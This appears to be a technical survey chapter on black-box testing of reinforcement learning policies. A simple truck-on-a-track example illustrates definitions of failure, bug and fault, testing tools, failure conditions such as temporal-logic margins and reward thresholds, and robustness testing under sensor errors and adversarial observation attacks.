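# Defining a functional fault in a reinforcement learning policy observed only through its inputs and outputs

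## What a tester can see of a policy, and what failure, bug and fault mean

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The software acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself so as to collect more. What comes out of the training is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. (The agent is whatever acts on the rule, such as a car, a robot arm or a player in a game.)

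A functional fault is, roughly, something wrong with the policy that makes the agent fail at its job. In an ordinary program, a developer who sees a failure can look for the line of code that caused it, change the line and check that the failure has gone. A neural network has no such line, only weights. A tester who sees only the policy's inputs and outputs has even less to work with, and must decide what counts as a fault before looking for one. Researchers have not agreed on what should count. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies and listed the field's peculiar definitions of failure among its four key challenges, because they make faults hard to identify.

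### The policy and its environment

Most of this literature describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A deterministic policy is a function π from S to A, and training searches for the π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. An episode is one run of the policy from one of the states designated as possible starts to an end state.

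Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) built two benchmarks in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* in which a truck moves along a line and must not drive past the end. The example here is a simplified version that leaves out the packages their truck carries and the random failures of its acceleration and braking. The track ends at position 10, and a state is a position and a speed. At each step the policy accelerates, holds or brakes, which changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1 without taking it below 0. The truck then advances by its new speed. Passing position 10 counts as failure, but stopping there does not.

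The policy under test accelerates while the position is below 6 and brakes otherwise. Here is what it does starting from rest at positions 0 and 2.

| Step | Action | Speed | Position (start at 0) | Position (start at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | accelerate | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | accelerate | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | accelerate | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | brake | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | brake | 1 | 9 | 11, failure |
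| 6 | brake | 0 | 9, stopped | – |

The policy takes the same five actions in both runs, but only one run fails. Among whole-number starting positions from 0 to 10, a run from rest fails only if it starts at 2. Starting closer to the end is therefore not always more dangerous. From rest at 3, the truck accelerates twice, reaches 6 at speed 2, and stops at 7.

### Test cases and verdicts

Testing such a policy means choosing a start, letting the episode run and judging the record. The term "input" can be confusing here because the policy receives a new state at every step. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the test case as the initial configuration of the environment. They change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. The configuration can include more than a position on a track, such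 as where the obstacles are or how strong gravity is.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, add one more ingredient, a key (or random seed) that fixes every chance event in the simulator. A test case x is then the pair (s₀, key), and running it produces a record τ of states, actions and rewards:

exec(x, π) = ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂, s₂, r₂, …⟩ = τ

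The oracle, the procedure that gives the verdict, applies a testing criterion TC to that record:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), which is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

For the truck, TC returns 1 if any position in the record exceeds 10. If x₀ and x₂ are the starts from rest at positions 0 and 2, then O(x₀, π) = 0 and O(x₂, π) = 1. The key has no effect here because the truck's environment is deterministic.

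The oracle's verdict depends only on the record, so two networks with entirely different weights get the same verdict on x₂ if they drive the truck identically from there. The formula takes both a policy and a start, and a failure belongs to the pair. This policy fails from the start at 2 but not from 0, and a more cautious policy does not fail from 2. Authors disagree about the word "fault" partly because some attribute the failure to the policy and others to the start.

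### Access to the policy and access to the environment

Testers of neural networks usually classify their methods by how much information about the network each one requires. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) distinguishes three levels. White-box testing requires the system's internals and its training data, data-box testing requires only the training data, and black-box testing requires neither. The paper adopts data-box testing on the grounds that testers often have an agent's training data but not its internals.

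The labels are used loosely. To shrink the search, their data-box method groups states for which the agent's Q-values (its estimates of the future reward from each available action) fall into the same buckets. A policy delivered as a sealed product outputs an action but no Q-values, so the method needs access to the agent's internals.

Training data is also weak evidence because a failure in the training log came from an earlier version of the policy, and the final policy may have learned to avoid it. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for predicting which configurations will make an agent fail, handles these outdated failure labels by rerunning the configurations with the final agent.

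*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter black-box assumption, under which the tester sees the state, action, reward and next state at each step but none of the agent's parameters. Anyone testing a proprietary agent or a third-party service is in this position, as is a truck tester who has the table above and has never been told about the number 6.

The methods differ at least as much in their access to the environment, which none of these levels covers. With the least access, a tester can only collect logs of the running system. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that this yields little when safety is at stake, because unsafe states are hard to record on a real system, and they conclude that a simulator is often inevitable. With more access, the tester can configure the simulator. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in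 Reinforcement Learning*, treat both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. They assume only that they can give the simulator an initial state and a random seed, which is enough to compute O(x, π). The method of He and colleagues requires a little more, because it trains a second agent on the records of the first and runs both from the same start, but it still doesn't require knowing the transition function.

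Jain and colleagues' method requires far more. It has to determine whether some other policy could have stayed safe whatever the random outcomes, so it needs every state that could follow from a given action in a given state. It uses only the action the policy chooses in each state and never reads the network's weights. A method can therefore treat the policy as a black box and still require full access to the environment, so a reader who sees only the label "black-box" will underestimate what the method needs to run.

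Even a complete model doesn't guarantee an answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, value iteration, a standard algorithm, almost always ran out of its 12 gigabytes of memory while it was still laying out the states. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) describe another algorithm, which works backwards from the failing states and takes linear time in theory, but they call it unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to work through. The truck problem can be solved by hand because only a few dozen of its states matter.

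### Failures, faults and bugs

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and it can lie dormant until something activates it. The truck fits these definitions well enough, since whatever is wrong with its policy lies dormant from 0 and becomes active from 2.

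(The words are not stable even among engineers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form that error takes in the software. The error then comes before the fault instead of after it. "Error" is a word best avoided here.)

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter in that definition because somebody has to judge which defect was the cause, even when the tester can read the whole policy. The truck's rule is only a dozen words long, yet its fault could be either of two things. The threshold could be too high, since changing the 6 to a 5 makes the truck that starts at 2 stop safely at 6. Or the fault could be that the rule ignores speed, since keeping the 6 but forbidding any speed above 2 makes the same truck stop at 8. Both repairs make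 every standing start safe.

The judgement is harder with a neural network, partly because nobody expects the network to be right every time. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary programs, where any gap between the actual and the expected output indicates a bug. A trained classifier is not guaranteed to be completely accurate, so a wrong label does not necessarily indicate a bug.

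Unlike a classifier, which has a right label for each input, a policy usually has no right action for each state. Lin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning only scores an action with a reward, whereas ordinary deep learning would mark it right or wrong. In both runs the policy accelerated at position 3 or reached it by accelerating, and one of the runs ended well, so it is unclear whether accelerating there was a mistake.

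A policy can also fail without having done anything wrong. If the truck is at position 9 with speed 3, braking reduces the speed to 2 and the truck still moves to 11, which no policy could have prevented. *Debugging a Policy* (2022) therefore counts a situation as a bug only when some alternative policy would do better. Betten and colleagues reach the same view by considering test cases, since a test that no policy can pass gives no information about the quality of the policy being tested. The standing start at position 2 does qualify as a bug, because a policy that held the truck still would never fail from there.

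A bug in this sense is a state, and it may occur long before anything goes wrong. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every previous state in that run from which the car could still have avoided the crash is also a bug, including the one where it turned a corner 27 steps earlier. The policy's action at the corner may have been a good one.

"Bug" also has a second, much weaker meaning. He and colleagues use "optimality bug" for any start from which a second agent collects more total reward than the agent under test, and in their experiments any margin was enough. They found an average of 2,518 such bugs per environment across five environments. An optimality bug need not involve a crash or a broken requirement, so this figure is not comparable to a count of crashes.

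### Five meanings of "fault"

The word "fault" is used even less consistently than "bug". Two more groups use it for things outside the policy. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 items from developers' forums and code repositories and built a taxonomy of mistakes in how people set up training, such as a badly designed reward function, too few training episodes, or a starting state that never varies. They did this for mutation testing, which plants known faults to see whether a set of tests detects them. *TopoMap* (2025) reports a similar sense from work on deep learning in general, where a fault is an inadequacy caused by a human mistake in development or training.

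Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, take the policy as given instead of testing it. The faults they study are actions that misfire while the agent carries them out. In their benchmarks, a fault mode is a function that takes the action the policy chose and returns the action the agent actually performs. A record indicates a fault if the policy and the simulator together would have been very unlikely to produce it, so the policy is part of the standard of correctness.

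| Authors | What they call a fault | In the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | an episode that contains a state in breach of a requirement | the whole run 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 |
| Mazouni and colleagues | an input that makes the policy fail | the standing start at 2 |
| Jain and colleagues | a state together with the action the policy takes in it | accelerating at position 5 with speed 2 |
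| Thomas and colleagues | a developer's mistake in reward, training or environment set-up | training that always started the truck at 0 |
| Natan and colleagues | an action that malfunctions in execution | brakes that do not respond |

The meaning of "fault" also shifts within single papers. Zolfagharian and colleagues first describe a fault as a problem in the policy that may lead to failure, then say that a functional fault happens when the agent takes an action that leads to an unsafe state, and finally give a formal definition in which the episode is faulty. They also define a reward fault as an episode whose total reward falls below a threshold. Mazouni and colleagues explicitly use the word as shorthand, writing of "fault-triggering solutions (faults for short)".

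This usually does little harm because the context makes the meaning plain, but it can mislead someone who compares totals. A hundred faulty episodes may begin from a hundred different starting states and all result from one fault. *CAFD* (2026) makes the same complaint about counting the wrong outputs of neural network classifiers, since a test set that produces many failures may have detected only a few underlying faults.

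The meanings also call for different repairs. Brakes that do not respond need a mechanic, and a bad training set-up needs a developer and a new training run. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that correcting the training code does not prevent the failures that come from an imperfect policy, and a policy can be imperfect even when its training code is correct.

A tester who sees only a policy's inputs and outputs can define a functional fault as a defect in the policy's decisions that causes avoidable failures on inputs the policy is meant to handle.

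We should look for the fault in the policy's decisions because such a tester can observe them. The two rival diagnoses of the truck also agree that a decision must change. Lowering the threshold and limiting the speed reflect different theories of what is wrong, but both change what the policy does at position 5 with speed 2. The word "avoidable" excludes the truck at position 9 with speed 3, where failure is unavoidable. "Meant to handle" requires someone to specify where the truck may start. If every trip begins at rest at 0, this policy never fails and so has no functional fault under this definition, although its rule is the same.

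The remaining term is "causes", and no record shows a cause directly. The tester has a run that failed, perhaps some neighbouring runs that did not, and any further trials the simulator allows. A fault reported on that basis is still adjudged or hypothesized, as in the 2004 definition.

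## Writing the condition that makes an episode a failure

The truck fails if its position ever exceeds 10. This condition takes one line to write, and any two testers would apply it the same way. For most tasks, the condition takes more thought. A tester can forbid certain states, require events to happen in a certain order or by a deadline, set a minimum total reward, or measure how close the run came to a breach. The same run can pass under one of these conditions and fail under another.

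### Forbidden states

Zolfagharian and colleagues define functional faults by forbidden states, which are states that violate a requirement. A single forbidden state makes the episode faulty, regardless of how much reward the agent has collected. In their running example, a car drives on a highway, and the forbidden state is a collision.

A condition on individual states is the easiest kind to apply, because the tester checks one state at a time and can stop the run at the first breach. However, a near miss passes, as does a run in which the agent does nothing useful.

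Rules about what happened earlier are also hard to check from a single state. Another example from Zolfagharian and colleagues is a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign. A car that is ten metres past the sign and moving may have stopped at the line and pulled away, or it may never have slowed down. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so the tester needs the earlier part of the record, or a state with an extra variable for whether the car has stopped.

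### Conditions over time

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" to conditions on single states, usually with a time window. "Reach position 8 within 6 steps" is an "eventually" condition. The truck that starts from rest at 0 meets it at step 4, but the one starting from rest at 3 stops at 7 and violates it, although it never comes near the end of the track.

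A rule of the form "never do A before B" can be written with "until". For example, the car must stay behind the line until it has come to a halt. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses the standard definition of "until", which requires the awaited event to happen within the window. A car that turns off before the sign and never halts therefore fails, though most people would say it had obeyed the rule. The tester can restore the everyday meaning by adding "or never crosses the line".

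Some conditions depend on the whole run. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) points out that a reward based on a formal specification usually cannot be split into rewards for single steps. One of its examples is a sequence of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The truck's run from 0 has this form, with three accelerations and then three brakes, and recognizing it requires looking at more than one step. Many goal checkers test only the final state, so their conditions leave out how the agent got there.

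### Reward thresholds

A tester who uses a reward threshold doesn't have to list requirements, because the training set-up already contains a reward. In the highway example, the car gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. With a threshold of 100, a car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout has a reward fault, even though it hits nothing.

A policy can earn more reward by breaking a rule than by following it. If the reward depends on arrival time, a car that ignores the stop sign arrives sooner and scores higher. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that a penalty for unsafe actions may not be enough, because the total reward can still look acceptable. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) keeps the same pair of faults, with running a red light as one and arriving late as the other.

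Suppose the truck earns one point for each unit of track it covers, and a run has a reward fault if it ends with fewer than 3 points.

| Start | Positions | Points | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at rest at 0 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 | 9 | no | no |
| at rest at 2 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 9 | yes | no |
| at rest at 5 | 5, 6 | 1 | no | yes |
| position 9, speed 3 | 9, 11 | 2 | yes | yes |

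The safe run from 0 and the unsafe run from 2 earn the same total, so no threshold on the total can separate them. The stop-sign problem also occurs here. A truck that starts at 2 and stays on the track can cover at most 8 units, so this one earned more by driving off the end than it could have in any safe run from 2.

The run from 5 is a fault only if someone wanted the truck to go further. Using a single threshold for all starts also produces failures that no policy could safely avoid. For example, a truck starting from rest at 8 has only 2 units of track left. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a reward fault as a total below the threshold, but their formula also includes a total equal to it. A truck that starts at position 6 with speed 3 earns exactly the threshold of 3 points, so it has a reward fault by the formula but not by the description.

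### STARLA's search for functional faults

Zolfagharian and colleagues left reward faults for future work and built STARLA, a program that searches for functional faults. It is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best, and its candidates are whole episodes. It starts from 1,500 random runs of the agent and favours episodes on three grounds:

- The total reward is low.
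- A classifier trained on earlier episodes predicts a functional fault.
- The policy was nearly undecided, meaning that its chosen action was only slightly more probable than the runner-up.

STARLA makes new episodes by joining two old ones at states with similar Q-values, or by altering one state slightly and letting the agent continue from there. After at most ten generations, it runs the candidates and keeps those that the agent can reproduce and that end in failure.

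STARLA reads Q-values, so it uses more than the policy's inputs and outputs, and Lin and colleagues class it as white-box. A tester without access to Q-values can still use the definitions of the two faults.

The experiments used two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, earning a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. A functional fault occurs when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley to the top of the right-hand hill. In the version used in the experiments, leaving by the left border is a functional fault.

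| Task | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, initial runs free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole, initial runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, initial runs free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, initial runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

On average, STARLA's lead is 32% in Cart-Pole and 19% in Mountain Car if someone else supplies the initial runs, and 25% and 11% if the tester has to generate them. All four differences are statistically significant.

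A third of the Cart-Pole agent's random runs failed, so its faults were easy to find. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that the standard reward does little to discourage leaving the track, because the agent only stops earning points. They expect far fewer functional faults in real systems, so these results are weak evidence of how well STARLA would find faults in an agent that rarely fails.

In some of the failures, STARLA also altered what the agent observed. If the agent departed from the planned episode during the final check, STARLA replaced the observed state with the recorded one and tried again. The two states were usually similar, but a strict tester might class such a run as a failure under disturbed observations.

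Zolfagharian and colleagues count a Cart-Pole episode as a failure only if the cart leaves the track, because only that can cause damage. A pole that tips more than 12 degrees also ends the episode, but they treat this as normal behaviour. Oddly, this means the agent can avoid a failure by letting the pole fall. They overlook this option when explaining one of the rules they extracted from the faulty episodes to describe when the agent fails. The rule covers a cart close to the right border with its pole leaning hard to the right, where they write that the agent "has no choice" but to push right and cross the border.

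### Measuring how near a run came to a breach

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish a truck that stops at 10 from one that stops at 7. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position and speed, can also score a run numerically. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) presents several measures of how far a run is, in space or in time, from satisfying or violating a condition.

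This number is usually called robustness, which can be confused with an agent's tolerance of disturbances. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* calls it the "STL satisfaction value" for that reason. This report uses the shorter term "margin."

Write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of condition φ at time t. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the rules for building it up, except for "eventually":

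- For a basic condition f(x) ≥ 0, the margin is the value f(x(t)).
- For "not φ", it is −ρ(φ, t).
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
- For "always φ", it is the smallest margin of φ at any time in the window.
- For "eventually φ", it is the largest.

The rule for "eventually" follows from treating the word as an "or" over the time steps, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) does.

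The truck's condition is "always 10 − position ≥ 0", so its margin is the smallest value of 10 − position during the run. If the truck starts at rest at position 0, the values are 10, 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the margin is 1. If it starts at rest at position 2, they are 8, 7, 5, 2, 0 and −1, so the margin is −1.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run satisfies the condition if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. The theorem doesn't cover a margin of zero, and definitions differ on that case. A basic condition holds at zero in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), whereas *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* requires a value above zero. The truck that starts from rest at 1 stops at exactly 10 and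 has a margin of 0, so it passes only because the rule allows stopping there.

| Start, at rest | Furthest position | Points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The margin helps a tester find failures as well as judge episodes. From position 0 to position 2, the points stay at 9 while the margin falls by one at each step, so a tester who starts at position 0 and follows the falling margin soon reaches the failure. But a search that starts at position 5 and accepts only lower margins gets stuck at position 4, because the margin falls from 4 to 2 there and then rises to 3 at position 3.

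A margin also depends only on the quantities in the condition. A truck parked at 9 for the whole episode has a margin of 1, the same as the truck that started at 0, reached speed 3 and braked just in time. The tester can add a speed limit, but taking the smaller of the two margins then means comparing distance with speed, which requires choosing how to scale one against the other.

For deadlines, it may be more natural to measure the margin in time, as *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) does. If the truck has to reach 8 by step 6 and gets there at step 4, it has two steps to spare.

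### Reward as a guide to failures

Testers often use reward to decide where to look for failures, even when a different condition defines a failure. Lin and colleagues argue that this works poorly once an agent is well trained, because its rewards are high almost everywhere. The four agents they tested each failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests.

The alternative, Prior Random Testing, chooses tests without using states, actions or rewards. The tester first names the values that should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. The program spreads its tests evenly over the possible starting conditions but tries the region around those values first. MDPFuzz is an existing tool guided largely by reward. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find one failure.

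| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid (a walking robot) | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

In Cart Pole, every passing run earned exactly 500 points, so reward could not be used to tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one. The truck has the same problem between 0 and 2. All three reward-guided tools in the comparison did worse there than random testing. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, reward was misleading because the agent also earned little from some starts that it handled safely.

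Mountain Car is the exception. Passing runs with low rewards surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found one in 96 tests. Prior Random Testing did less well because its designers had expected the failures to be in the middle of the valley, and they were not quite there. So reward can still be a good guide to a well-trained agent's failures if it gets worse as failure approaches. A tester can check this by plotting the rewards of some passing runs.

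Two other things limit the comparison. Lin and colleagues note that many of the rival tools are designed to find as many failures as possible, whereas this experiment measured the effort needed to find the first one. In Humanoid, the advantage over two of the reward-guided tools was not statistically significant.

### Failures without a crash

A team of service robots can complete every request while one of them stands idle all day. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, treat this kind of outcome as a failure. If agent i collects total reward xᵢ in an episode with N agents, they compute Jain's fairness index:

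J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²))

The index J is 1 if all N agents earn the same amount and 1/N if one agent earns everything. An episode fails if J is at or below a threshold. In a foraging task with three agents, the threshold was 0.67, which is about the value of J when two agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing, since (1 + 1 + 0)² / (3 · 2) = 0.667.

The other two tasks, in which agents cover landmarks or chase prey, had no such natural level, so Wang and Xie looked at the scores from random runs and chose 0.80, a level that was clearly unfair but not too common. A threshold chosen this way partly determines how many failures there are to find. In 18,000 episodes of random testing on teams whose agents had learned independently, about 0.5% of episodes failed in the landmark task, 5% in the chase and 26% in foraging.

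The search program FairTest found more failures in all three tasks than the four methods it was compared with. Like STARLA, it reads Q-values. Its figure for foraging, 20,592, exceeds the stated budget of 18,000 episodes, so it cannot be a simple count of failures within that budget.

Wang and Xie acknowledge that the index does not depend on the overall size of the rewards. Rewards of 3, 1 and 2 give the same score as 6, 2 and 4. A team whose members all do equally little gets a perfect score, and if they all earn nothing, the formula becomes 0/0 and the score is undefined. The fairness condition therefore needs a second one requiring the team to get some work done.

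### Formal specifications of the simulator and the learner

A "formal specification" can also describe the learning problem or the learning algorithm instead of the policy's behaviour. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari, Johnsen and colleagues, 2023) gives specifications for reinforcement learning problems and for a family of algorithms that includes Q-learning. Its tests automatically generate many inputs and check that a stated property holds for each.

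In one example from *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024), a car has to brake before an obstacle, and if it is moving forward, braking must never move it backward. In another, a learner should choose a random action with probability ε and otherwise the highest-rated action. With |A| available actions, it should choose an action other than the highest-rated one with probability ε(|A| − 1)/|A|, and the test checks this statistically.

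Varshosaz and colleagues planted faults in the programs to measure how good the tests were. For three quarters of the example problems, the tests detected at least 90% of the planted faults. Generic tests, which a developer can reuse on any problem written with the same library, detected almost half of all the planted faults.

Ghaffari says the method excludes the policies that the algorithms produce, so it would not find the truck's fault. The method is still worth applying first, because if a bug in the simulator let braking push the truck backward, the tester could not trust a pass or a fail under any of the conditions above.

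### Signs of a vague condition

If two competent testers watch the same recording and disagree about whether the agent failed, the instruction they were given may be vague. Suppose the pole in Cart-Pole falls over near the middle of the track after 100 steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues would record a normal run, but Lin and colleagues would record a failure because they require both the pole and the cart to stay within their limits. Lin and colleagues would also count a Mountain Car that is still in the valley after its 200 steps as a failure, while Zolfagharian and colleagues would not. Each group's condition is precise, but the instruction they share, to test whether the agent can balance a pole or climb a hill, is vague.

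Another sign of a poorly written condition is that an agent can pass by doing nothing. A parked truck never goes beyond position 10. A Cart-Pole agent that drops its pole at once never leaves the track, so it never fails under Zolfagharian and colleagues' condition. A tester can easily check for this by running a policy that does nothing and seeing how often it passes.

The usual remedy is to also require progress. For the truck, the condition could become "always 10 − position ≥ 0, and eventually, within 6 steps, position − 8 ≥ 0". The overall margin is the smaller of the two parts' margins. A truck parked at 0 has margins of 10 and −8, so it now fails by 8 units. The run from 0 under the original policy still passes, with a margin of 1.

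The run from 3 stops at 7 and now fails by one unit. Among the eleven standing starts from 0 to 10, failures rise from one to five, although the policy has not changed.

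## Choosing the inputs: robustness failures and functional failures

The count of five failures in eleven assumes that the truck can start at any whole-number position from 0 to 10, that it always starts at rest, that its sensors are correct and that its brakes work. If any of these assumptions changes, the count can change too, even though the policy and the failure condition stay the same. The tester therefore has to decide which inputs the policy is supposed to cope with, and that decision also settles what kind of failure a crash is. (From here on, the truck again fails only by passing position 10.)

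### What a tester can vary

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, describe three places where something can interfere with an agent: the state it observes, the action it carries out, and the environment itself. Let D_s be the change to the observed state and D_a the change to the action. Each step of a run is then

aₜ = D_a(π(D_s(sₜ))), with sₜ₊₁ drawn from T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

where T is the transition function actually in force, which may differ from the one the agent trained with. (Their benchmark can also falsify the reward, but a finished policy doesn't look at its reward when it chooses an action.)

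A tester can also change the start state or how other agents behave. Gu and colleagues treat an interfering robot arm as part of the environment, but other agents are worth listing separately because they can adapt to what the policy does.

Each kind of change can push the truck off the track:

| What changes | Example | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | at rest at 2 instead of 0 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 |
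| Environment | a slope carries the truck 1 unit further at each step | 0, 2, 5, 9, 12 |
| Observations | the position sensor reads 2 too low | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 13 |
| Actions | the first brake command has no effect | 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 |
| Other agents | another truck bumps it 2 units forward after it stops | 0, 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, 11 |

The last four runs start from rest at 0, a start the policy otherwise handles. In the sensor example, the truck reaches 6 at speed 3 as usual, but the sensor reads 4, so the policy accelerates again. The truck reaches 10 at speed 4. The policy then brakes, but the truck moves 3 more units, to 13.

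Only the wrong reading at 6 does any harm, so someone who wanted to crash the truck would need to falsify only that one. At 0, 1 and 3 the policy would have accelerated anyway, and at 10 it still brakes.

### One crash, two classifications

A robustness failure is one that appears only when something disturbs the observations, the actions or the surroundings. This definition depends on what counts as normal. If the operator guarantees an exact position reading, the overrun from 0 is a robustness failure. If the sensor's data sheet allows errors of up to 2 units, a reading of 4 at position 6 is a normal input, and the same overrun is a functional failure.

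The simulator can hide this choice. If its standard version already adds sensor noise, a wrong reading is part of the test case, because the random seed determines it. If the standard version has a perfect sensor and the tester adds the same wrong reading by hand, most people would call it a disturbance, even though the policy receives identical numbers.

A policy that allowed for the error could also have avoided the overrun. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies a defence that tracks every state consistent with what the agent has seen so far, then picks the action with the best worst case. If the error can be up to 2 units either way, a reading of 4 means the truck is somewhere from 2 to 6. At 6 with speed 3, only braking keeps it on the track, so a cautious policy would brake.

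The sensor errors the tester allows can also determine which repairs work. With an exact sensor, lowering the policy's threshold from 6 to 5 made every standing start safe, and so did forbidding speeds above 2. If the reading can be 1 too low, the policy with the lower threshold behaves just like the original and fails again from a standing start at 2. The policy with the speed limit stays on the track from every standing start, even with readings 2 too low.

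A sensor error in the other direction can hide a fault from a tester. If the sensor reads 2 too high, the original policy starts braking at 4 and is safe from every standing start, including 2.

### Is it fair to falsify what the policy sees?

Zolfagharian and colleagues object to most earlier testing of reinforcement learning agents because it relied on attacks that alter states. They argue that such attacks produce unrealistic states and episodes, and are meant mainly to test robustness rather than whether the policy meets its requirements.

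Their definitions make the objection more precise. An episode is valid if the environment's transition function allows every state in it to be reached from the start. It is executable if the policy would choose the recorded action in each state. The true positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 13 form a valid episode because the truck can move that way. But this policy brakes when the observed position is 6, so the episode is not executable. If the sensor is wrong only at position 6, the observed positions become 0, 1, 3, 4, 10. The truck then seems to have moved 1 unit at speed 3, which is impossible in this environment.

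The objection is good when a tester invents a wrong reading with no reason to think the sensor could produce it. It is much weaker when errors are part of normal use. Gu and colleagues point out that sensor noise and time delays can make observations differ from the true state. The rule that the truck must not pass 10 still applies when the sensor is slightly off. If the operator needs the truck to work with a cheap sensor, handling that sensor's errors is one of the requirements.

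In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) treat random noise as a special kind of attack. In one of their examples, a falsified altitude reading makes a spacecraft fire its thrusters too late. They argue that a faulty sensor and an attacker expose the same weakness, the model's sensitivity to particular inputs.

That is reasonable for finding a weakness but misleading for estimating how often it causes failures. Suppose each of the truck's readings is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units, independently and with equal probability. When the truck starts from 0, only the reading at 6 affects the outcome. Two of the five errors bring that reading below 6, so the truck fails in 40% of runs. An attacker who can choose the error within the same limits makes it fail every time.

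### Observation attacks, early and recent

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), by Huang and colleagues, is usually the starting point for this line of work. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits them with first exposing how vulnerable reinforcement learning agents are to altered observations. Behzadan and Munir then showed that altered inputs that worked against one network could also work against another with a different architecture, so the attacker did not need to see inside the target. According to *ARB4WM* (2026), later attacks altered only selected video frames and still degraded the agent's long-run behaviour.

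*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets clearer limits on what an attacker may do. The attacker can change each observed number by at most ε, while the robot's true state follows its normal dynamics. A tester could set ε from a sensor's data sheet. The attacker prepares using only recordings of safe runs, which may come from a different policy, and never needs the target's parameters.

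*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the complaint about unrealistic states. The method trains a second network to reconstruct undisturbed states, and treats a state as unrealistic if this network reconstructs it badly. It then adjusts the false states to reduce the reconstruction error. This only partly answers Zolfagharian and colleagues, because a state can look realistic and still be false, like the reading of 4 when the truck is at 6.

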